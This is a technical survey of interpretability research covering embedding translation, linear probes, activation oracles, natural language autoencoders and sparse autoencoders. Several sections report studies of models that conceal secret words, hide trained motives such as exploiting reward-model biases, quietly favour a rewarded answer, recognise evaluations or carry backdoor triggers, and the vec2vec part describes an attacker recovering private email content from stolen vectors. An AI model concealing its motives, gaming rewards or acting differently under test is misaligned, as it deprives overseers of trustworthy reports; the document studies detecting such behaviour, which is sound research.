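Text embedding models, also called encoders, turn a passage of text into a single vector and place passages with similar meanings close together. Different encoders use incompatible coordinates. Given the vectors that two encoders produce for the same passages, it's easy to learn how to translate one encoder's vectors into the other's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn such a translation without any shared passages.

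In the scenario for the vec2vec method, an attacker has stolen a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor the encoder that produced them. The attacker knows something general about the texts, such as their language, and can run a different encoder on any text. Vec2vec translates the stolen vectors into this second encoder's coordinates, where existing tools can extract information from them.

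The translator uses an input adapter to turn the unknown encoder's vectors into a shared format, a common network to process them, and an output adapter to turn the result into vectors for the known encoder. Another pair of adapters handles the opposite direction. In the main experiments, Jha and colleagues trained the system on a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different passages of *Natural Questions*, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia.

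Training combines four objectives:

- The translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the two apart while the translator learns to prevent this. They also compare the two encoders' vectors in the shared format.
- Converting a vector into the shared format and back into its original coordinates should return the same vector (reconstruction).
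- Translating a vector into the other encoder's coordinates and back should also return the same vector (cycle consistency).
- The dot products among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space (vector space preservation).

The first three aren't enough to guarantee a correct translation. Suppose the translator swapped football and cooking, turning each football passage into the vector of a cooking passage and vice versa. If the two groups had the same size and shape, the overall distribution would still look right, and translating back would undo the swap. Relations with other subjects can reveal the mistake, because football passages should be closer to passages about athletics than cooking passages are. But if the entire set of vectors had an exact symmetry that swapped the two subjects, comparing dot products wouldn't reveal the error either.

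#### Accuracy and failures

Jha and colleagues tested translations among five encoders by looking for the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. The translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. Three of the encoders share a base model, BERT, and their vectors could be matched almost perfectly without translation, so pairs with different base models provide stronger evidence. Translating from GTE to GTR, for example, gave 91% accuracy, compared with 0% without translation.

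Every part of the method seemed necessary for this pair. Removing any one of the dot-product objective, cycle consistency and the discriminator for the shared format reduced accuracy to 0%. But training was unstable. For encoders with different base models, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, so an unlucky start could also explain a result of 0%. A real attacker would have no correct pairs for measuring accuracy and would need another way to tell which attempt had worked.

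The translators also performed worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, their accuracy between encoders with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy to and from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%. With 10,000 vectors from GTE instead of a million, accuracy was 1%, but with 50,000 it was 81%.

Jha and colleagues then used an existing tool to reconstruct text from the translated vectors. For some pairs of encoders, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. The test was lenient, since a reconstruction counted if the language model GPT-4o judged that it leaked any information. One reconstruction correctly indicated that an email concerned an expense report but was far from an exact copy.

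In the experiments on medical records and emails, the translator also had an advantage that an attacker might lack, because it had already trained on the unknown encoder's vectors for Wikipedia passages. Someone who stole a database of medical records would have only the vectors for those records, and might not be able to collect texts on similar subjects.

#### Matching clusters instead

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, obtained similar results with a simpler method that is much closer to matching triangles. It starts by shifting each set of vectors so that its average is zero and scaling every vector to length 1. It then divides each set into 20 clusters, computes the cosine similarities among the cluster centres and looks for the ordering that best aligns the two tables:

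maximise Σ S_A(i, j) × S_B(π(i), π(j)) over all orderings π.

S_A and S_B are the tables for the two encoders, and the sum covers every pair of clusters i and j. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 clusters, so the program uses an approximate search, repeats it 30 times and keeps the best result. The two sets contain different passages, but both should have clusters for common subjects.

The program then describes every vector by its similarities to the matched centres. It pairs each vector from one encoder with the average of the 50 most similar vectors from the other, and finds the rotation or reflection that best fits these pairs. It applies this transformation, looks for closer pairs and fits it again, repeating these steps many times. The program averages successive transformations, so the final one may not be an exact rotation.

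Repeating the clustering with different random starts makes the result more stable. Dar used 60,000 sentences, including 8,192 set aside for testing, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while training vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar's method was 96% to 100% accurate on the same five encoders. For GTE and GTR, it sometimes reached a worse solution, with an accuracy of about 90%, and increasing the number of clusters from 20 to 30 made this less common.

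The success of an almost pure rotation suggests that these encoders arrange ordinary English passages in similar ways, though the arrangements are not identical up to rotation. Even after refinement, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average vectors lowers these figures. An approximate match can still be enough to identify the right item, as with the triangle whose sides were slightly wrong.

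### How much geometry do different systems share?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as evidence for a stronger version, in which a program can learn to translate between text models' representations without paired examples. Two studies from 2026 examine what converges.

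In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike by chance. Many global measures of similarity give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and these scores rise with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high maximum by chance.

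To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs correspond, recomputed the scores, and counted only the similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled results. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the original score is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity between vision and language models largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar close neighbours in both kinds of model, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

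In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison mixed up two questions, because the local measure used only which items are neighbours, while the global measures depended on numerical similarities. For a fairer comparison, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two models shared, ignoring the lengths.

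By this measure, global structure also converged as models became more capable. The agreement weakened when You and colleagues required the distances to match too. They gave each shared link the weight exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its scaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but about 0.00007 when τ is 0.01.

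The 2026 studies compared models for different media, so their results are consistent with vec2vec's success with text. The results help explain why translation to and from CLIP was less reliable. They also suggest that methods that match exact distances will fail in cases where it's still possible to match which items are related.

There is some evidence for shared relations across human brains too. In *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from electrodes implanted in 19 epilepsy patients who had looked at the same pictures. The researchers tried to convert one patient's responses into another's by pairing up the electrodes, by rotating the responses, or by applying any linear transformation. A general linear transformation has the most freedom to fit the data, so they fitted each method to 80%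 of the pictures and tested it on the rest. Rotation, which preserves the angles between responses, worked best on the new pictures. The study supports a shared geometry, but the responses were already matched picture by picture, so it doesn't show that anyone could match them without knowing which picture produced each response.

### What the method needs

Before obtaining a reference, an interpreter can check for symmetry by searching for reorderings that leave the unlabelled table almost unchanged. Any items that such a reordering swaps will be hard to tell apart, whichever reference the interpreter uses. More neurons or states may help, as they did in the digit classifiers, but only if their relations to the existing ones break the symmetry.

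It's harder to establish that the reference and the unknown system learned from similar data. Suppose someone matched a clothing classifier's ten outputs to the digit reference. One of the 3,628,800 orderings would still fit best, and the program would report that the neuron for sandals stands for 7. The interpreter could notice that the fit is poor compared with other digit classifiers, but that wouldn't be enough to find the right labels. The reference would have to include sandals, because matching can't name a concept that appears in no labelled system.

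Even a correct match identifies only what a neuron or state corresponds to, not how the network computes that state or whether later layers use it. Still, someone who has only a table of unlabelled vectors may have no better option than matching. Researchers with a working language model have a much easier task, because they can make their own reference by running the model on texts whose properties they already know.

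## Decoders trained on activations: probes and verbal descriptions

Researchers who can run a language model can label examples of its states themselves, without relying on labels from another network. They feed the model texts whose properties they know, save the activations and train a decoder to predict the properties from them. They have to know which layer and token each activation came from, but almost nothing about how the network computed it. The decoder learns from the examples whatever else it needs to interpret the activations, or already has that information because it is a copy of the model that produced them.

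### Linear probes

The simplest of these decoders is a linear probe, which computes

p(property | h) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns w·h + b into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Suppose we want to detect the word "not" in the toy transformer's final stream. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the state after "not good", (3, −2), gets a probability of σ(2) = 0.88, and the state after "good", (0, 4), gets σ(−1) = 0.27.

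The probe doesn't need individual coordinates to mean anything. If the stream were rotated, a new probe trained on the rotated states would learn a rotated w, but the old probe would fail because its weights only suit the network it was trained on.

The labels don't fully determine what a probe detects. A probe with w = (0, −1) and b = 0 also separates the two states, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.02, but it responds to criticism rather than to the word "not". On "not superb", whose final state is (3.6, 4.4), it gives 0.01, while the other probe gives 0.93. To tell the two probes apart, we need a text that contains "not" but isn't critical.

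A probe may also do the task itself. For example, an activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a powerful probe trained to predict parts of speech could memorise the usual one for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this by giving every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and training probes to predict these labels too. The network can't have learned labels made up afterwards, so a probe can only predict them by memorising.

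They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points, and is better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy. In tests on ELMo, a 2018 language model, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers.

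Control tasks can detect when a probe has memorised words, but they don't detect every shortcut. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a guessing game called Taboo. Each copy was supposed to keep one of five words secret, with four copies per word. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from activations recorded while a model answered an unrelated request. But activations from the same 20 models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise the models instead of the words. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this, and conclude only that each model carries a persistent trace that correlates with its word. Testing the probes on models excluded from their training data would be a stricter check.

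Probes for deception have a similar weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews several studies of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes that ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one in 96% to 99.9% of pairs. But the probes also responded to some scenarios that were only about deception, and the deception in the test data was already visible in the text. Parrack and colleagues found only a weak benefit from giving a monitor a probe's scores as well as the text.

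Even a probe that passes every such control shows only that a property is decodable. For example, the probe with w = (1, 0) detects "not" in the toy network's final state, where the network no longer uses it.

### Asking questions about activations

A probe predicts only the property it was trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. Their method extends LatentQA, which earlier researchers had tried on narrower tasks.

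An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, a program changes the residual stream at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the copy's own state at that position, v is the activation to be read, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), then h′ is (3, 9). The formula keeps v's direction and discards its length, so the oracle can accept vectors of very different sizes.

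Much of the oracle's ability to interpret activations comes from being a copy of the original network. It uses the same coordinates, and its layers can already turn directions in those coordinates into words. But the activations come from the middle of the network and enter near the start, so the copy still has to be trained to interpret them there.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions given to a model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others turned existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions. The rest supplied activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and asked for the tokens just before or after them. This last task needs no human labels, because any text supplies the answers. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

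The most informative tests concerned secrets that did not appear in the text. Some models had a secret Taboo word, some had learned to assume that the user was of a particular gender while denying it, and some followed encoded instructions that they were not supposed to reveal. The oracles had trained only on activations from the models as they were before they acquired these secrets, so they could not have learned the secrets during training. They named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three tasks, the oracles did worse than prompting methods that have no access to activations, such as getting a model to continue a text that begins "The secret is".

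In a fourth test, the oracle's input was the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's activations on the same harmless prompt. For one model, the oracle's output correctly described the fine-tuning as involving risky financial advice. Training on more kinds of task usually improved results, and the full mixture of tasks gave the best results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

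These results are good evidence that oracles can read information from activations, though 21% is far from reliable. Success is less informative when the answer is in the text. Li and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï also reviews, found that a reader with only the transcript could solve existing benchmarks for such decoders. They also found that decoders often report facts stored in their own weights instead of facts stored in the other model's. Since an oracle is a copy of the model it reads, the two usually store the same facts, which makes this error hard to notice.

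#### Oracles with blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle reads a fine-tuned model worse after training on that model's activations. They compared oracles trained on the original Qwen3-8B, on a Taboo model with a different secret word, and on a Taboo model with the same word as the model under test. The table shows the results for models that were trained only on Taboo and had learned to give hints.

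| Oracle trained on | Exact word recovered | Exact word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model therefore tended to miss "leaf" but still find "moon" in another model. All oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints, and the differences were smaller.

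Linear probes could still find the secret word inside the oracle, even though the oracle's answers left it out. The suppression appeared in the oracle's middle to late layers. Training may have rewarded ignoring the word, because it was present in every activation the oracle trained on but was never the answer to a question. An auditor who trained an oracle on a suspicious model could have the same problem with anything that model always represents.

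The 94% in this study is hard to compare with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for their Taboo models, which started from a different base model and were fine-tuned on data that was 90% ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues added the chat because narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace that is unusually easy to read.

### Descriptions that have to reproduce the activation

A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may guess that it does. Labelled training data also limits researchers to properties they already know how to establish. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to do without questions or labelled data. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

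A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to return the original activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a learned linear map. Training minimises the average of

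‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the average is (0.5, 0.5) and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.18, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Always returning the average would give 0.

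Unmodified copies can't do this, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Training therefore starts with examples from Claude Opus 4.5, which read excerpts of text and listed the features that a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each excerpt ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. No human labelled any activations, but the NLA learned what an explanation looks like from another model's guesses.

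Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstruction objective does not require readable text, and in early experiments without the initial examples, some runs produced garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

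The two copies could still have used a private code within normal-looking English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the points in them and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

#### Testing the descriptions by intervention

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the model's state at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the state with the edited reconstruction had no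 effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

The edited description contained "mouse", so the added vector might have made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Editing the description so that even numbers were "penalized" made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

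*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", the study took the activation for "king", subtracted that for "man", added that for "woman", and gave the result to NLAs for four open models. The descriptions contained the fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies where the third word alone never suggested the answer. No text had produced the combined vectors, so the verbalizers must have been decoding directions in activation space.

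#### Auditing and evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had read documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models prefer it. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

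The NLA's own training text did not mention the fictional study, but the NLA started as a copy of the model that had been trained on documents about it. Starting from a copy is useful for an auditor, who can also copy the suspicious model, but the verbalizer might have drawn partly on what it had already learned about the study. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the reward models behind them. When agents could search the documents used in the model's first stage of training, they usually found the study almost immediately, and an NLA did not help further.

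Researchers have also used verbal descriptions to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description indicated a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. While solving the coding problems, it hardly ever mentioned a test openly. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adding a vector associated with being tested raised it.

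These changes support the claim that the NLA detects something related to being in a test, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the changes don't show what that something is. A state that registered only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the measure only for comparisons. An awareness rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 26% probability to being in a test.

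#### False statements

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. For a text about Korean historical records, another description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

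Anyone can check these claims against the text. A claim that the model was planning to deceive someone, for example, is much harder to check, and such claims may be false at a different rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for independent evidence. When early versions of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

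### Can a false description identify the right activation?

Šekrst and Geld argue that the false statements follow from the training objective. They imagine a description that makes two claims, first that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and second that the model has decided to make bad news sound gentler. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the activation. If so, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with a false account of the state's purpose, without lowering the score much. The score depends on where the words move the reconstructed vector, and a false phrase can move it to the right place.

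The successful edits are only a partial answer. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" produced a vector that affected the model's choice, so the word corresponds to a direction with an effect. But Šekrst and Geld note that the vector might work like an additional instruction that penalises even numbers. In that case, the experiment would show what the vector does when added, but not whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers.

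Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments, but Denamganaï tested a prediction closely related to theirs on a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each activation, the NLA's reconstructor turned several competing descriptions into vectors, and Denamganaï selected the description whose vector was closest in direction to the activation. This favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and its vectors were compared with the activation itself, whereas a human reader would have only the descriptions.

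The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then changed one claim in each description, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", and left the rest almost untouched. The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval (47% to 73%) includes the 50% expected from guessing.

The next table shows how much various changes to the descriptions increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation. With unchanged descriptions, the angle was about 22°.

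| Change to the description | Effect on its meaning | Average increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with the description of another conversation | Different subject | 23.86° |
| Paraphrase it lightly | None | 1.78° |
| Change one claim | One claim becomes false | 0.06° |
| Swap one word mechanically | Uncertain | 0.05° |

The reconstructor therefore penalised a true paraphrase about 30 times more than a false claim in nearly the same words. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, but the 60.2% figure is less certain than it looks. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true, but such descriptions often contain invented details. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test also covered only 35 conversations and one NLA, and only claims that could be checked against the conversation text.

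Reading the reconstructor's output with a small trained probe might work better than comparing angles. The probe distinguished original descriptions from superficially altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for angles. Denamganaï has not tried the probe on the false claims.

Zhang and Turner changed the examples used at the start of training. Denamganaï reports that an NLA that began with implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the standard NLA's 0.70. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA, whose share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. Nobody had checked how accurate that judge was, but the comparison suggests that good reconstruction does little to eliminate false claims.

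### Rewarding true claims and reading more of the network

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to make NLAs for Qwen3-8B more accurate. After the usual training, they added a short phase in which a language model rewarded claims that agreed with the text and penalised claims that contradicted it. This substantially increased the share of checkable claims that were true. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. The reward also can't directly correct claims about Qwen3-8B's planning or motives, because those claims can't be checked against the text.

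They also gave the verbalizer more input. A standard NLA receives an activation from one layer at one token, but some information is easier to find elsewhere. For several Taboo models, even an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the secret word more often when it received an activation from an earlier layer. The improved verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers at once, plus a weighted average of earlier tokens' activations. The reconstructor still has to reproduce only layer 24, so training may not reward the verbalizer for describing information from the other layers. The combined changes improved most of the scores in their tests.

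Some of these tests covered information that Qwen3-8B doesn't readily report, such as an essay writer's native language or the period in which an author wrote a book. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The descriptions made information in the text more usable for this model. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

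All the scores rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at identifying the period of a book and at naming a plausible method behind the answer to a mathematics problem. This is further evidence that a description can become less useful to a reader while becoming better at reproducing an activation.

More training and more layers also failed to improve the NLA's results on a test of whether its descriptions show which information the model used, and not just which information can be decoded. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark next to a wrong option served as a misleading hint. The NLA's description had to reveal whether the hint had caused the mistake, which the researchers determined by removing the hint and asking again. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations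 may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

Compute is another obstacle, since an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but whether information survives depends on how widely it is spread across the text. The Taboo word was most visible at the start of a response, so averaging diluted it. Signs that a model had made up a result were present throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the window grew longer than the passage.

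#### Information that doesn't reach words

Even a verbalizer whose descriptions were all true would leave out whatever it couldn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a trigger hidden in training that changes the model's behaviour. The model may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it. The oracles that failed to name their own secret word clearly show that a verbal decoder can omit information that a probe can read.

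An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, but this doesn't measure how much important information is missing. The score gives large differences between activations more weight than small ones, whatever their effect on the output. A direction responsible for 1% of the variance could determine whether a model answers yes or no, yet omitting it from a description would lower the FVE by at most 0.01.

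## Splitting activations into features

A description in words covers an activation as a whole. If neural networks are like compiled programs, as Olah suggests, interpreting them first requires a way to divide activations into variables. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are poor candidates for these variables, even though each can be read separately.

A single unit can respond to unrelated features (properties the network represents) even when the network keeps those features completely separate. Suppose two units together store whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. If the direction for French is (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for dogs is (−0.71, 0.71), the second unit holds 0.71 both for a French text about cooking and for an English text about a dog. Someone who looked only at that unit would find no common theme. But the two directions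 are perpendicular, so the dot product of the state with (0.71, 0.71) is 1 for every French text and 0 for every other text.

Shi and colleagues describe another cause. Some toy networks have enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but their random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training leaves them there.

A better choice of directions solves both problems. Superposition is harder to deal with, because the network then represents more features than it has dimensions. The idea depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each property corresponds to a direction and that an activation is approximately their weighted sum:

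h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. If there are more directions than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions fit in a plane at 120° to each other: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we take the dot product of the state with the feature's direction and apply ReLU.

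| Active features | State | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other two dot products should be 0 but are −0.5. ReLU removes this interference by turning the negative values into 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, each reduces the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. If feature 2 has a strength of only 0.4, the dot products for features 1 and 2 are 0.8 and −0.1, and ReLU turns the −0.1 into 0, so feature 2 is lost.

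A better decoder subtracts the smallest of the three dot products from each of them and multiplies the results by 2/3. This gives the exact strengths when one or two features are active. But no decoder can distinguish all three features at equal strength from no features, because the three directions cancel out.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. If each feature is active in a share p of inputs, independently of the others, dropping one causes an error in that same share. With the overlapping directions and the ReLU readout, errors occur only when at least two features are active, which happens in a share 3p² − 2p³ of inputs. If p is 1%, that is 0.03% of inputs instead of 1%. If p is 50%, both arrangements cause errors in half of inputs, and above that the overlapping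 one is worse.

Small networks do learn such arrangements. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues found that toy models that had to compress sparse features arranged them in triangles, pentagons and pairs of opposite directions.

Feature directions can overlap much less in larger networks. Among any three directions of length 1 in a plane, at least one pair has a dot product of 0.5 or more in size. For 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2's residual stream, this lower limit is 0.035, and randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about that much. These small overlaps still add up when many features are active. If 64 features with random directions are active at equal strength, their total interference with the reading of another feature is typically around 0.3 times that strength.

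### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the plane we chose the directions ourselves, but in a trained network nobody knows them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large sample of activations without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers,

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list,

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

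Researchers call each entry of z a latent. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of W_dec, and these directions form the dictionary. Latents are part of the autoencoder, not the network, so whether they correspond to the network's features is an open question.

Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F),

where F is the number of latents. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting how heavily. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The decoder directions also have to keep length 1. Otherwise, as Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out, a rescaling symmetry like that of ReLU networks would remain, and an SAE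 could lower the penalty just by halving a latent and doubling its direction.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has no biases. For the state (1, 0), it produces z = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds the state exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. For (0.5, 0.87), it produces z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds the state as (0.25, 0.43), so the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35.

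Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. A typical TopK SAE for the smallest GPT-2 replaces the stream's 768 numbers with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active for each token.

The latents then need labels. A common method collects the passages that activate a latent most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. Another model then uses this description to predict which new passages activate the latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used up to 15 passages to write each description and 100 to test it. Half of the test passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. A high score shows that the description predicts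 when the latent is active, but it doesn't show that the network uses the latent's direction.

### When can a dictionary recover the network's features?

Even ideal data determine a dictionary only up to order, sign and scale. The sum stays the same if we reorder the directions, double a direction and halve its strength, or reverse the signs of a direction and its strength. SAEs fix the scale by setting the length of each direction, and the sign by not allowing negative strengths.

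An SAE can recover the directions up to these symmetries only if the activations are sums of a few fixed directions, with little left over, and the features occur in enough different combinations. If features 1 and 2 in the plane always appear together at equal strength, the data contain only their sum, and nothing would lead an SAE to split it. Many properties of language occur together in this way.

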